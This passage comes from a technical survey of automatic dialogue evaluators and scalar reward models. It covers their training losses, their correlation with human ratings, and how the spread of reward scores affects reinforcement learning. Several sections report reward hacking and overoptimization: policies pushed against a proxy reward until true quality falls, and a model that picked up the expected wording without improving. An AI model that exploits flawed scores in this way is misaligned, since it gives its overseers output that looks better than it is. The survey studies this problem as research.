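| BERT-RUBER | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% |
| RUBER, larger version | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% |

DEB was the most accurate on random replies, but its accuracy fell the most on the harder, word-sharing replies. It recognized only 45.6% of these as bad. Training on more random replies from Reddit raised its accuracy on random replies from 72.7% to 84.2%, but on word-sharing replies only from 58.1% to 59.8%.

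DEB still agreed with people more than the other evaluators did. On 500 replies from five chatbots, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.11 for RUBER and 0.02 for BERT-RUBER.

Training DEB on the harder, word-sharing replies for just 100 contexts, about 1% of those available, raised the proportion of such replies it recognized as bad from 45.6% to 70.9%. After training on the full set as well as the random replies, its accuracy reached 92.7% on the harder test and 88.7% on the random one.

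Oddly, the evaluators ended up doing better on the harder test than on the one with random replies. They had probably learned, at least in part, to recognize how annotators write when asked for a bad reply. Those replies average 13.8 words, while the good ones average 10.1. They also never appear as good replies to other contexts, so a model can learn to spot them without using the context. Random sampling prevents this by using the same replies as both good and bad examples. After training with word-sharing replies as its only bad examples, the larger RUBER reached 90.5% on the harder test but only 64.0% with random replies, which a model that had learned to recognize relevance should have rejected easily.

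The bad replies in DailyDialog++ are irrelevant to the conversation, and Sai and colleagues did not test false ones. A wrong date for the sinking of the Titanic is closer to the question than the remark about cake is to the push-ups, so evaluators trained on random replies would probably reject the wrong date even less often.

### Corrupted replies and correlation

In 2022 *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported that every trained metric it examined failed to recognize degenerate replies that people spot easily, even though high correlation with human judgments had seemed to validate such metrics. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, turned the problem into a benchmark with four kinds of corrupted reply:

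- a reply with a speaker's name tag in front
- one fixed reply used for every context
- an ungrammatical reply
- a repetition of the conversation so far

The evaluators they tested include UniEval, from 2022, and PromptEval, which prompts a large language model to judge the reply.

UniEval's training probably makes it hard for the model to reject replies that repeat the context. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) used replies from other conversations as the bad examples for the coherence score, as in RUBER. A copy of the context is as closely related to it as any text can be, and nothing in that training marks copying as bad.

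An evaluator's correlation with human ratings may not show whether it is robust, because correlation and robustness depend on different replies. Researchers usually calculate correlation on the output of ordinary chatbots, which rarely just repeat the conversation, so an evaluator's score for a repetition barely affects the correlation. Suppose an evaluator has a correlation of 0.50 on normal replies. If one reply in a hundred is a repetition that people rate two standard deviations below average and the evaluator scores two standard deviations above, the correlation falls only to about 0.44. If the test contains no repetitions, it stays at 0.50 and the fault goes undetected. The fault matters much more if developers train a chatbot on the score, as Sinha and colleagues propose for MaUdE, because training can make the overrated replies common.

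An evaluator can also agree well with people on ordinary test sets while ignoring grammar almost entirely. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) describes an evaluator trained on human ratings of how appropriate a reply is. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of relevance but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar, and the paper notes that grammar has little to do with appropriateness.

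Later researchers kept the method but looked for more useful negative examples. PONE, a successor to BERT-RUBER, changes how training picks its negative samples, according to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022). Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, use a margin loss much like RUBER's, but replace random replies with deliberately misleading ones and scores with distances between vectors. They combine the resulting small model with a large language model because they found that small models often accept misleading replies, while large ones reject bad replies well but have trouble judging between several good ones.

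Automatic evaluators can also penalize a bad reply too little. The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a contest in which organizers gave evaluators answers that fitted the source material but not the question. Most of the evaluators lowered their ratings, but by much less than the organizers wanted. Nearly all of these answers had nothing to do with the question, so the average rating should have been close to zero.

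## USR: five qualities combined into one score

A low score from ADEM or RUBER doesn't show what is wrong with a response. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) designed USR to keep that information by scoring several qualities separately before combining them into a total. Like C-ADEM and the first half of RUBER, USR needs no reference.

USR was tested on two collections of conversations. In Topical-Chat, speakers discuss interesting facts, and a chatbot has to use a given fact in its response. In PersonaChat, the chatbot has to use an assigned persona instead.

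### Three models for five qualities

USR scores a response on five qualities: whether it is understandable, sounds natural, fits the conversation so far, is interesting, and uses the fact or persona well. The scores come from three versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on about ten times as much text.

The first version is a language model trained further on the conversations. It hides one word of the response at a time, estimates that word's probability given everything around it, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Mehri and Eskenazi don't divide the sum by the number of words, so longer responses tend to score lower. Ten words with a probability of 0.5 each give −6.9, and twenty such words give −13.9, although they are no less natural.

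The other two versions learn to tell real responses from random ones, as in RUBER, and the score is the estimated probability that the response is real. One reads the conversation together with the fact, and the other reads only the fact. For each quality, USR uses the version whose scores agreed best with human ratings of that quality:

| Quality | Human scale | Model on Topical-Chat | Model on PersonaChat |
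|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | Language model | Language model |
| Natural | 1–3 | Language model | Real or random, full context |
| Maintains context | 1–3 | Real or random, full context | Real or random, full context |
| Interesting | 1–3 | Real or random, full context | Real or random, full context |
| Uses knowledge | 0–1 | Real or random, fact only | Real or random, full context |

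To measure interest, Mehri and Eskenazi rely on the same effect as in BERT-RUBER, where stock replies score lower than specific ones. Their instructions to raters also describe a dull response as a generic one. But a response can be specific and still boring, and this score would not detect that.

Mehri and Eskenazi combined the qualities by fitting a regression that predicts people's overall rating from their ratings of the five qualities, then applying it to the models' scores instead of the human ratings. USR therefore scores each quality without supervision but relies on human ratings to set the weights.

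The table also shows that USR has fewer than five independent scores. Call the language-model score m and the full-context score d. If the regression is linear, the total on PersonaChat is

total = w₀ + w₁m + (w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)d

where w₁ is the weight of being understandable and w₂ to w₅ are the other four weights. Five qualities have become two numbers before the regression adds anything up.

### How well it agreed with people

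Mehri and Eskenazi report response-level Spearman correlations with overall quality of 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat. The second figure belongs to the full-context score alone, not to the combined one. The paper's main text and its appendix also label the Pearson and Spearman columns for overall quality in opposite ways. The appendix is probably right, because its figures for METEOR, a word-overlap metric that accepts synonyms, match the ones that Yeh and colleagues obtained a year later. On that reading, the results are:

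| Correlation with overall quality | Topical-Chat, Pearson | Topical-Chat, Spearman | PersonaChat, Pearson | PersonaChat, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Full-context score alone | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| USR, combined | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Combining the scores helped on Topical-Chat, at least by Pearson correlation, but on PersonaChat it lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.61 to 0.41. This is probably because the regression learned how much each quality matters to people, not how well each model measures it. The language-model score correlated at only 0.08 with overall quality on PersonaChat, but the regression still weighted it by how much people value understandability.

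USR's system-level Spearman correlation was 1.0 on both datasets. This is less impressive than it sounds because PersonaChat has four systems, counting the human writers, so a random score would rank them correctly one time in 24. F-1, a word-overlap metric, also reached 1.0 on PersonaChat, though its response-level correlation was about 0.13. F-1 is easy to fool, and on Topical-Chat a string of the ten most common tokens scored 3.6 F-1 points higher than a trained chatbot.

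Topical-Chat has five systems, but four of them are the same network with different settings for choosing words. Human raters gave two of these four systems average scores of 2.40 and 2.39, so ranking that pair correctly is mostly luck. When Yeh and colleagues ran USR again, the rank correlation was 0.9, which is the result of swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking.

### On data from other laboratories

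Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten datasets in 2021. Mehri and Eskenazi were the other two members of the team, so USR's designers helped to run the comparison. USR came out among the four best metrics for single responses, along with DEB and two others. GRADE represents the topics of a conversation as a graph and trains with a loss like RUBER's. USL-H combines three models, much as USR does, and one of them checks whether a response is grammatical. The response-level Spearman correlations were:

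| Test data | USR | USL-H | GRADE | DEB | Average of all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat, from the USR study | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| PersonaChat, from the USR study | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ConvAI2, from the GRADE study | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DailyDialog, from the GRADE study | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, from the GRADE study | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
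| Twitter, from the DSTC6 contest | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| FED, conversations with stronger chatbots | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 | not tested |

USR did well on its own two datasets and on ConvAI2, which is based on PersonaChat, but did much worse on other datasets. GRADE was the best of the four on ConvAI2 but did poorly on Topical-Chat and Twitter. Yeh and colleagues think that the training data explains part of this pattern, and that designers may also have fitted their metrics to the data they had.

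The subject of the conversations can't be the whole explanation, because USR's correlation was 0.06 on the DailyDialog responses in the table but 0.64 on another set of responses to DailyDialog conversations. The second set mixes human replies with the output of a simple recurrent network, while the first contains only the output of two stronger systems, so the bad replies in the second set are worse and easier to spot.

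Mehri and Eskenazi warned that USR might not work on retrieval chatbots, because such a chatbot could resemble USR's own real-or-random model too closely. But on the GRADE data, Yeh and colleagues found a higher correlation for retrieved responses (0.42) than for generated ones (0.15).

The plain average of all the metrics beat USR on all six datasets where Yeh and colleagues tested it. Some of those metrics use a reference response, which USR does not, so the comparison is uneven, but the result suggests that the metrics make partly different mistakes. The average is even harder to interpret than USR's score, because a low value could reflect a fault detected by any of the metrics.

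### Two chatbots with different strengths

For the ratings, Mehri and Eskenazi relied on six dialogue researchers instead of crowd workers. The raters first practiced on five conversations each, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. Three of them then rated each response, for 60 contexts from each dataset. Two of the PersonaChat chatbots show what an overall rating hides:

| Average human rating | Seq2Seq | KV-MemNN |
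|---|---|---|
| Understandable (0–1) | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Natural (1–3) | 2.64 | 2.70 |
| Maintains context (1–3) | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Interesting (1–3) | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| Uses knowledge (0–1) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Overall (1–5) | 3.47 | 3.25 |

Seq2Seq, a recurrent network that writes its responses, has the higher overall rating. It follows the conversation better and uses its persona more, but KV-MemNN, a memory network, gives more interesting responses. Someone who saw only the overall rating would pick Seq2Seq, whatever the chatbot is for.

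To see how much depends on the weights, put every quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an average of 2.56 on the scale from 1 to 3 becomes 0.78. Then calculate the total with three sets of weights:

| Weights | Seq2Seq | KV-MemNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each quality | 0.720 | 0.664 |
| 0.5 for interest, 0.125 for each of the others | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| 0 for knowledge, 0.25 for each of the others | 0.783 | 0.788 |

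A rater who gives half the weight to interest ranks KV-MemNN first. If the remaining weight is split evenly, KV-MemNN overtakes Seq2Seq once interest has more than about 0.43 of the total. A rater who doesn't care about the persona would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. These leads are small and rest on 60 responses per chatbot. But Seq2Seq's lead in the first row is not large either, and most of it comes from the persona.

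The raters weighted the qualities differently. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each of the five people who rated Topical-Chat. One rater gave the most weight to naturalness, while another gave more weight to whether the response used the fact. These weights come from Topical-Chat, so they don't show whether any rater would have preferred KV-MemNN on PersonaChat.

The published weights probably understate the differences between raters. Mehri and Eskenazi passed the original weights through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each weight and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the original weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the softmax turns them into 27%, 20%, 20%, 18% and 16%, so the last quality appears to account for 16% of the rating even though it has no effect on it.

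Weights also depend on whether people are judging a single response or a whole conversation. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), Mehri and Eskenazi repeated the analysis on the FED conversations. Being interesting, relevant and fluent counted most for a single response, while coherence, likeability and understanding the user counted most for a whole conversation. The figures for individual qualities need some caution, because when two ratings move together, a regression can shift weight from one to the other without predicting much worse. For single responses, "interesting" received 16% of the importance and "engaging" only 7%, though the two qualities are similar.

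Mehri and Eskenazi suggest adjusting USR's weights for a particular application or person. That would work if the score for each quality were accurate, but on PersonaChat the scores for context and interest are the same number, so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing if both are on the same scale. The combined score's correlation with human ratings of interest on that dataset was only 0.02, so a developer can't use it to find an interesting chatbot. Developers must also choose weights when they use reward models with attribute scores or rubrics with weighted criteria.

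### How much the qualities overlap

A single score would lose no information if the five qualities always rose and fell together. Mehri and Eskenazi present some evidence for a strong connection. When they predicted the overall rating from the ratings of the five qualities, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.9654 with the actual overall ratings. They conclude that the five qualities contain enough information to reflect overall quality.

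The order of the questions probably accounts for part of that figure. Raters scored the five qualities first and then answered an overall question that began "Given your answers above," so the regression was predicting a summary of the five scores from the scores themselves. A fairer test would collect the overall rating from people who had not seen the other questions.

Even if the five ratings predicted the overall rating perfectly, a reader could not recover them from the overall rating alone. The five scales allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, and the overall scale has only five values, so at least one overall rating must cover 22 or more combinations. Many of the 108 will be rare, because an incomprehensible response is seldom interesting, but the two chatbots above show that the remaining differences can matter.

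When a language model is the judge, its overall verdict may not summarize its scores for separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar regression on such verdicts. The criterion scores explained from 10% of the variance in the overall verdict (DeepSeek-R1-32B) to 74% (GPT-4o-mini). Squaring the human correlation gives about 93%, but it is a rank correlation, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The paper attributes the unexplained variance to hidden bias, but random variation or a legitimate quality missing from the list would also leave variance unexplained.

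A better argument for the single number is that people agree on it. On Topical-Chat, the average correlation between two raters was 0.72 for overall quality, higher than for any of the five separate qualities. On PersonaChat it was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for interest and 0.48 for naturalness, although agreement on the use of the persona was higher, at 0.81. We would expect this if an overall rating works like an average, in which some of the errors in the separate judgments cancel. This agreement makes the overall rating a steadier target for training. But two people can give the same response a 3 for different reasons, one because it is dull and the other because it is irrelevant.

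Lowe and colleagues, who kept only the overall rating for ADEM, had found that crowd workers agreed much less on some of the separate qualities. The median kappa between workers was 0.63 for overall quality and 0.57 for staying on topic, but 0.12 for how specific a response was and 0.05 for how much background it required. Ratings for staying on topic correlated at 0.72 with the overall ratings, and workers often gave the same number for both.

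Some of the raters' disagreement came from the questions they were asked. Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.31 when Lowe and colleagues asked how common a response was instead of how specific it was, and gave clearer examples. Mehri and Eskenazi's raters, who had long instructions and some practice, reached an average correlation of 0.58 on how interesting Topical-Chat responses were. Correlation and kappa are different measures, and being interesting is not quite the same as being specific, but separate qualities don't seem inherently too vague to rate.

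The raters may also cause some of the overlap. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of individual attributes, so that a fluent text seems more truthful. The topic ratings from ADEM's workers matched their own overall ratings more closely (0.72) than the workers matched each other (0.57), which is consistent with a halo effect.

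Experiments on how people fill in rating forms suggest the same thing. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that crowd workers' scores varied less when they rated several criteria at once. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) tested anchoring, in which a value shown beforehand pulls ratings toward it. The effect was somewhat stronger when people rated readability and coherence together than when they rated one at a time. Mehri and Eskenazi told their raters not to let one quality influence another, but the raters may not have been able to follow that instruction.

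Expertise also seems to affect how well raters separate criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely the scores for four criteria of a good summary agreed with each other. Experts separated the criteria far more sharply than crowd workers did. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, separated them about as sharply as the experts, with average agreement between criteria of 0.10 and 0.06, where 1 would mean identical scores. This measure also falls when a judge is harsher on one criterion than on another, so low values don't prove that the criteria are independent. Still, the four criteria would have looked much more redundant if only crowd workers had rated the summaries.

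The remaining overlap depends on which qualities are compared. *FineD-Eval* (2022) found correlations from 0.38 to 0.88 between the qualities of whole conversations in FED, and sorted ten of them into six groups. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant responses. Dropping one of those two ratings would lose little. But when two qualities have a correlation of 0.38, each accounts for only 14% of the variation in the other, so dropping one would lose most of what it measures.

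Current models can also score USR's qualities one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to score samples of USR's human-rated responses, with a separate request for each quality. On the qualities with more than two levels, the three models matched the rounded average human rating 59% to 66% of the time on Topical-Chat, while a single rater matched the average of the other raters 62% of the time. On PersonaChat, the models matched 58% to 61% of the time, compared with 73% for a single rater.

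## The scalar reward model: a score learned from pairwise comparisons

Researchers built ADEM, RUBER and USR to measure chatbots. Since about 2020, learned evaluators have mainly been used to train language models. Evaluators used this way are called reward models, and most of them learn from pairwise comparisons of responses to the same context, which is usually called a prompt in research on reward models.

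The encoder is a pretrained language model. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers replace that layer with a linear projection that turns the last token's vector into one number. This projection is the simple score head s = w · h + b. In most of these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt and response. The encoders range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

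*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known early example, InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers, then trained a reward model to predict which of the model's outputs people would prefer. Finally, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

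### From a choice to a loss

A comparison contains no number, so training needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive it from a simple account of how a person chooses. The person values the two responses at s_A and s_B, but random errors ε_A and ε_B disturb both values at the moment of choice. The person picks A if s_A + ε_A is larger than s_B + ε_B. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, their difference follows a logistic distribution. This gives

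P(A preferred) = P(ε_B − ε_A < s_A − s_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability, so the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred) = log(1 + e^(s_rejected − s_chosen))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The slope of the loss is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that the push is strongest when the scores are similar, but that holds only for pairs already in the right order. The slope is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the rejected response scores far above the chosen one.

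A gap between two scores has a definite meaning under this model. One point corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, and if three people in four prefer A, the best gap is log 3, or about 1.1. The gap doesn't show whether everyone leaned slightly toward A or most people strongly preferred it while a minority strongly disagreed. (With a mixed group of raters, the fitted ranking amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule, and no scores can fit preferences that run in a cycle.)

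In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that raters often record how much better one response is than the other, for instance on the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude. Yet almost everyone reduces these judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one get the same label.

### The missing zero point

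Now give the same two responses scores of 102 and 101. As with RUBER's loss, only the difference counts, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the general form of this result. If c(x) is any amount that depends only on the prompt x, then

[s_A + c(x)] − [s_B + c(x)] = s_A − s_B

Adding c(x) therefore changes no probability, no loss and no ranking within a prompt. The amount can be different for every prompt, which makes two good answers indistinguishable from two bad ones:

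| | Prompt 1, two good answers | Prompt 2, two bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings a person would give, from 0 to 4 | 4 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| Recorded comparison | First is better | First is better |
| One set of scores | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Another set with the same loss | 2 and 1 | 102 and 101 |

The second set places two bad answers a hundred points above two good ones and fits the comparisons equally well. The loss happens at labelling, because nobody recorded how good either pair was. ADEM's ratings did record this, though less precisely because some raters were harsher than others.

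Scores from real reward models are more comparable across prompts than the loss requires. A model uses the same encoder and weights for every prompt, so a feature such as a clear explanation probably raises the score wherever it occurs. To test how well scores track absolute quality, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a collection with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and a selection by the ratings themselves would average 3.73. The selections made by three reward models trained on comparisons averaged 3.20 to 3.27. Those made by three models trained on ratings averaged 3.28 to 3.33, though at least two of these models had HelpSteer in their training data.

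To test whether the level of the scores mattered, the two researchers generated extra responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score. This keeps the order of the responses to each prompt but removes most of the difference in level between prompts. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and two of the three largest drops were for models trained on comparisons. The level of a model's scores therefore carries useful information, even though pairwise training does not determine it.

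That information is far from complete. Moving the selection toward the right prompts, while keeping the order within each prompt, could have raised the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Then perfecting the order within each prompt would have added at most 0.06. Each response had only one rating, so part of the 0.36 to 0.48 gain reflects noise that no evaluator could predict.

Ratings can supply the missing level. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 2 and 1, each score is 2 points too low, so the average squared error is 4. The difference between the scores matches the difference between the ratings, so the part of the error due to differences is 0. The average score is 1.5 and the average rating is 3.5, so the part due to the average is (1.5 − 3.5)² = 4. Comparisons give no information about this second part.

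Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with both parts of this loss, with the first part alone, and with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. They started from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. On 1,123 new HelpSteer prompts, the model with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model trained without averages, and 0.11 points higher than the one with shuffled averages. It was slightly less accurate than the model without averages at ordering two responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

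They repeated the experiment with HelpSteer2, a later collection, and added a model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained with correct averages beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.18 points, but only 0.06 of that came from the averages. The model trained without averages, which had learned the size of each rating gap and not just the winner, already beat Bradley–Terry by the other 0.12. This suggests that reducing graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" can do more harm than losing the level. However, HelpSteer2 is a poor test of whether levels help, because its average ratings hardly differ between prompts.

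Better selection may not produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning gave the same result whether the data was filtered by raw scores or by scores with the prompt averages subtracted.

### What each use of the score needs

| Use | What the score must get right | Do comparisons fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | Order within a prompt | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Differences within a prompt, with enough spread | Differences yes, spread not always |
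| Quality threshold | A level with the same meaning for every prompt | No |

Best-of-n is the least demanding use of a reward model's score. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score is selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant, which is wrong for every response but still selects the best one. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter either, since scores of 0.001 and 0.002 lead to the same choice as 1 and 2.

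Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. RLOO, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. The difference determines how much more or less probable training makes that response. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give differences of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give 0.015, 0 and −0.015, so the training signal is a hundred times weaker.

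The usual training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − λ · KL

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(s/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.5, a one-point gap in score between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e², or about 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts.

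Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the spread of scores affects training. They measured spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long, even if the reward model orders every pair of responses correctly.

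For the experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgment. Razin and colleagues used it to label comparisons and trained five reward models on them. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons used responses written by the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and how many used responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection. A sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM with the same order but compressed differences. Because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information, they first put all the reward models on a common scale. These are four of the models and ArmoRM itself:

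| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

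They then trained the policy with RLOO against each reward model and measured how much its true quality, as scored by ArmoRM, improved. The compressed copy raised quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models even raised quality more than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

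The negative correlation is partly an artifact, since it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow to train with. Accuracy also mattered more with longer training, when quality leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. High variance is also not enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and there was no matching gain in true quality. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

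The most demanding use of the score is as a quality threshold, where a developer might keep every training example that scores above some cutoff, whatever its prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer data. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. Cutoffs set to limit the share of bad responses transferred better. For four of the six models, the share of kept responses with a rating below 2 changed by less than five percentage points.

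### How far a policy can be pushed against the score

Training a policy against a reward model can go wrong in the same way as selecting tweets by their ADEM score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, their formula for reinforcement learning is

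gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

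Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons. They prove a bound for a simplified case in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8 for n = 8,192. The first term alone would allow a gain of four standard deviations. But the smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimizing harder doesn't help once K exceeds the data term. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that term by at most 0.69, which is enough to justify doubling n once.

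In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy reached grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%.

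These figures measure agreement with a gold model that is itself a scalar reward model, so people might rate the selected responses differently. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and left training a policy to future work.

Over-optimization can appear much earlier when answers are judged on correctness. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used several reward models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each question about science, mathematics, coding and other subjects. With some of the existing reward models, accuracy leveled off or fell as the number of candidates grew.

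After training against FsfairX, a scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 59.4 to 73.6 on MT-Bench, but only from 1.0 to 1.3 on Arena-Hard v2, a more difficult test. Training against a scalar score can bring a large improvement, but its size depends heavily on the test.

Researchers disagree on whether quality must eventually fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that too much training against a flawed score will eventually lower quality, and that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline but helps less each time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is more cautious, citing a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The cautious view is better, since a score that is wrong by a constant does no harm however large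 n becomes. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization makes more common.

In one example of such an error from the same paper, a prompt change raised the measured agreement between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

### What the benchmarks test

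Most reward-model benchmarks test only whether the better response to a prompt gets the higher score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made this harder by setting one good response against three bad ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The last column shows the best result in their published comparison, by the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

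| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognize | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Whether a response obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | When to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Responses that stay on topic | 98.4 |
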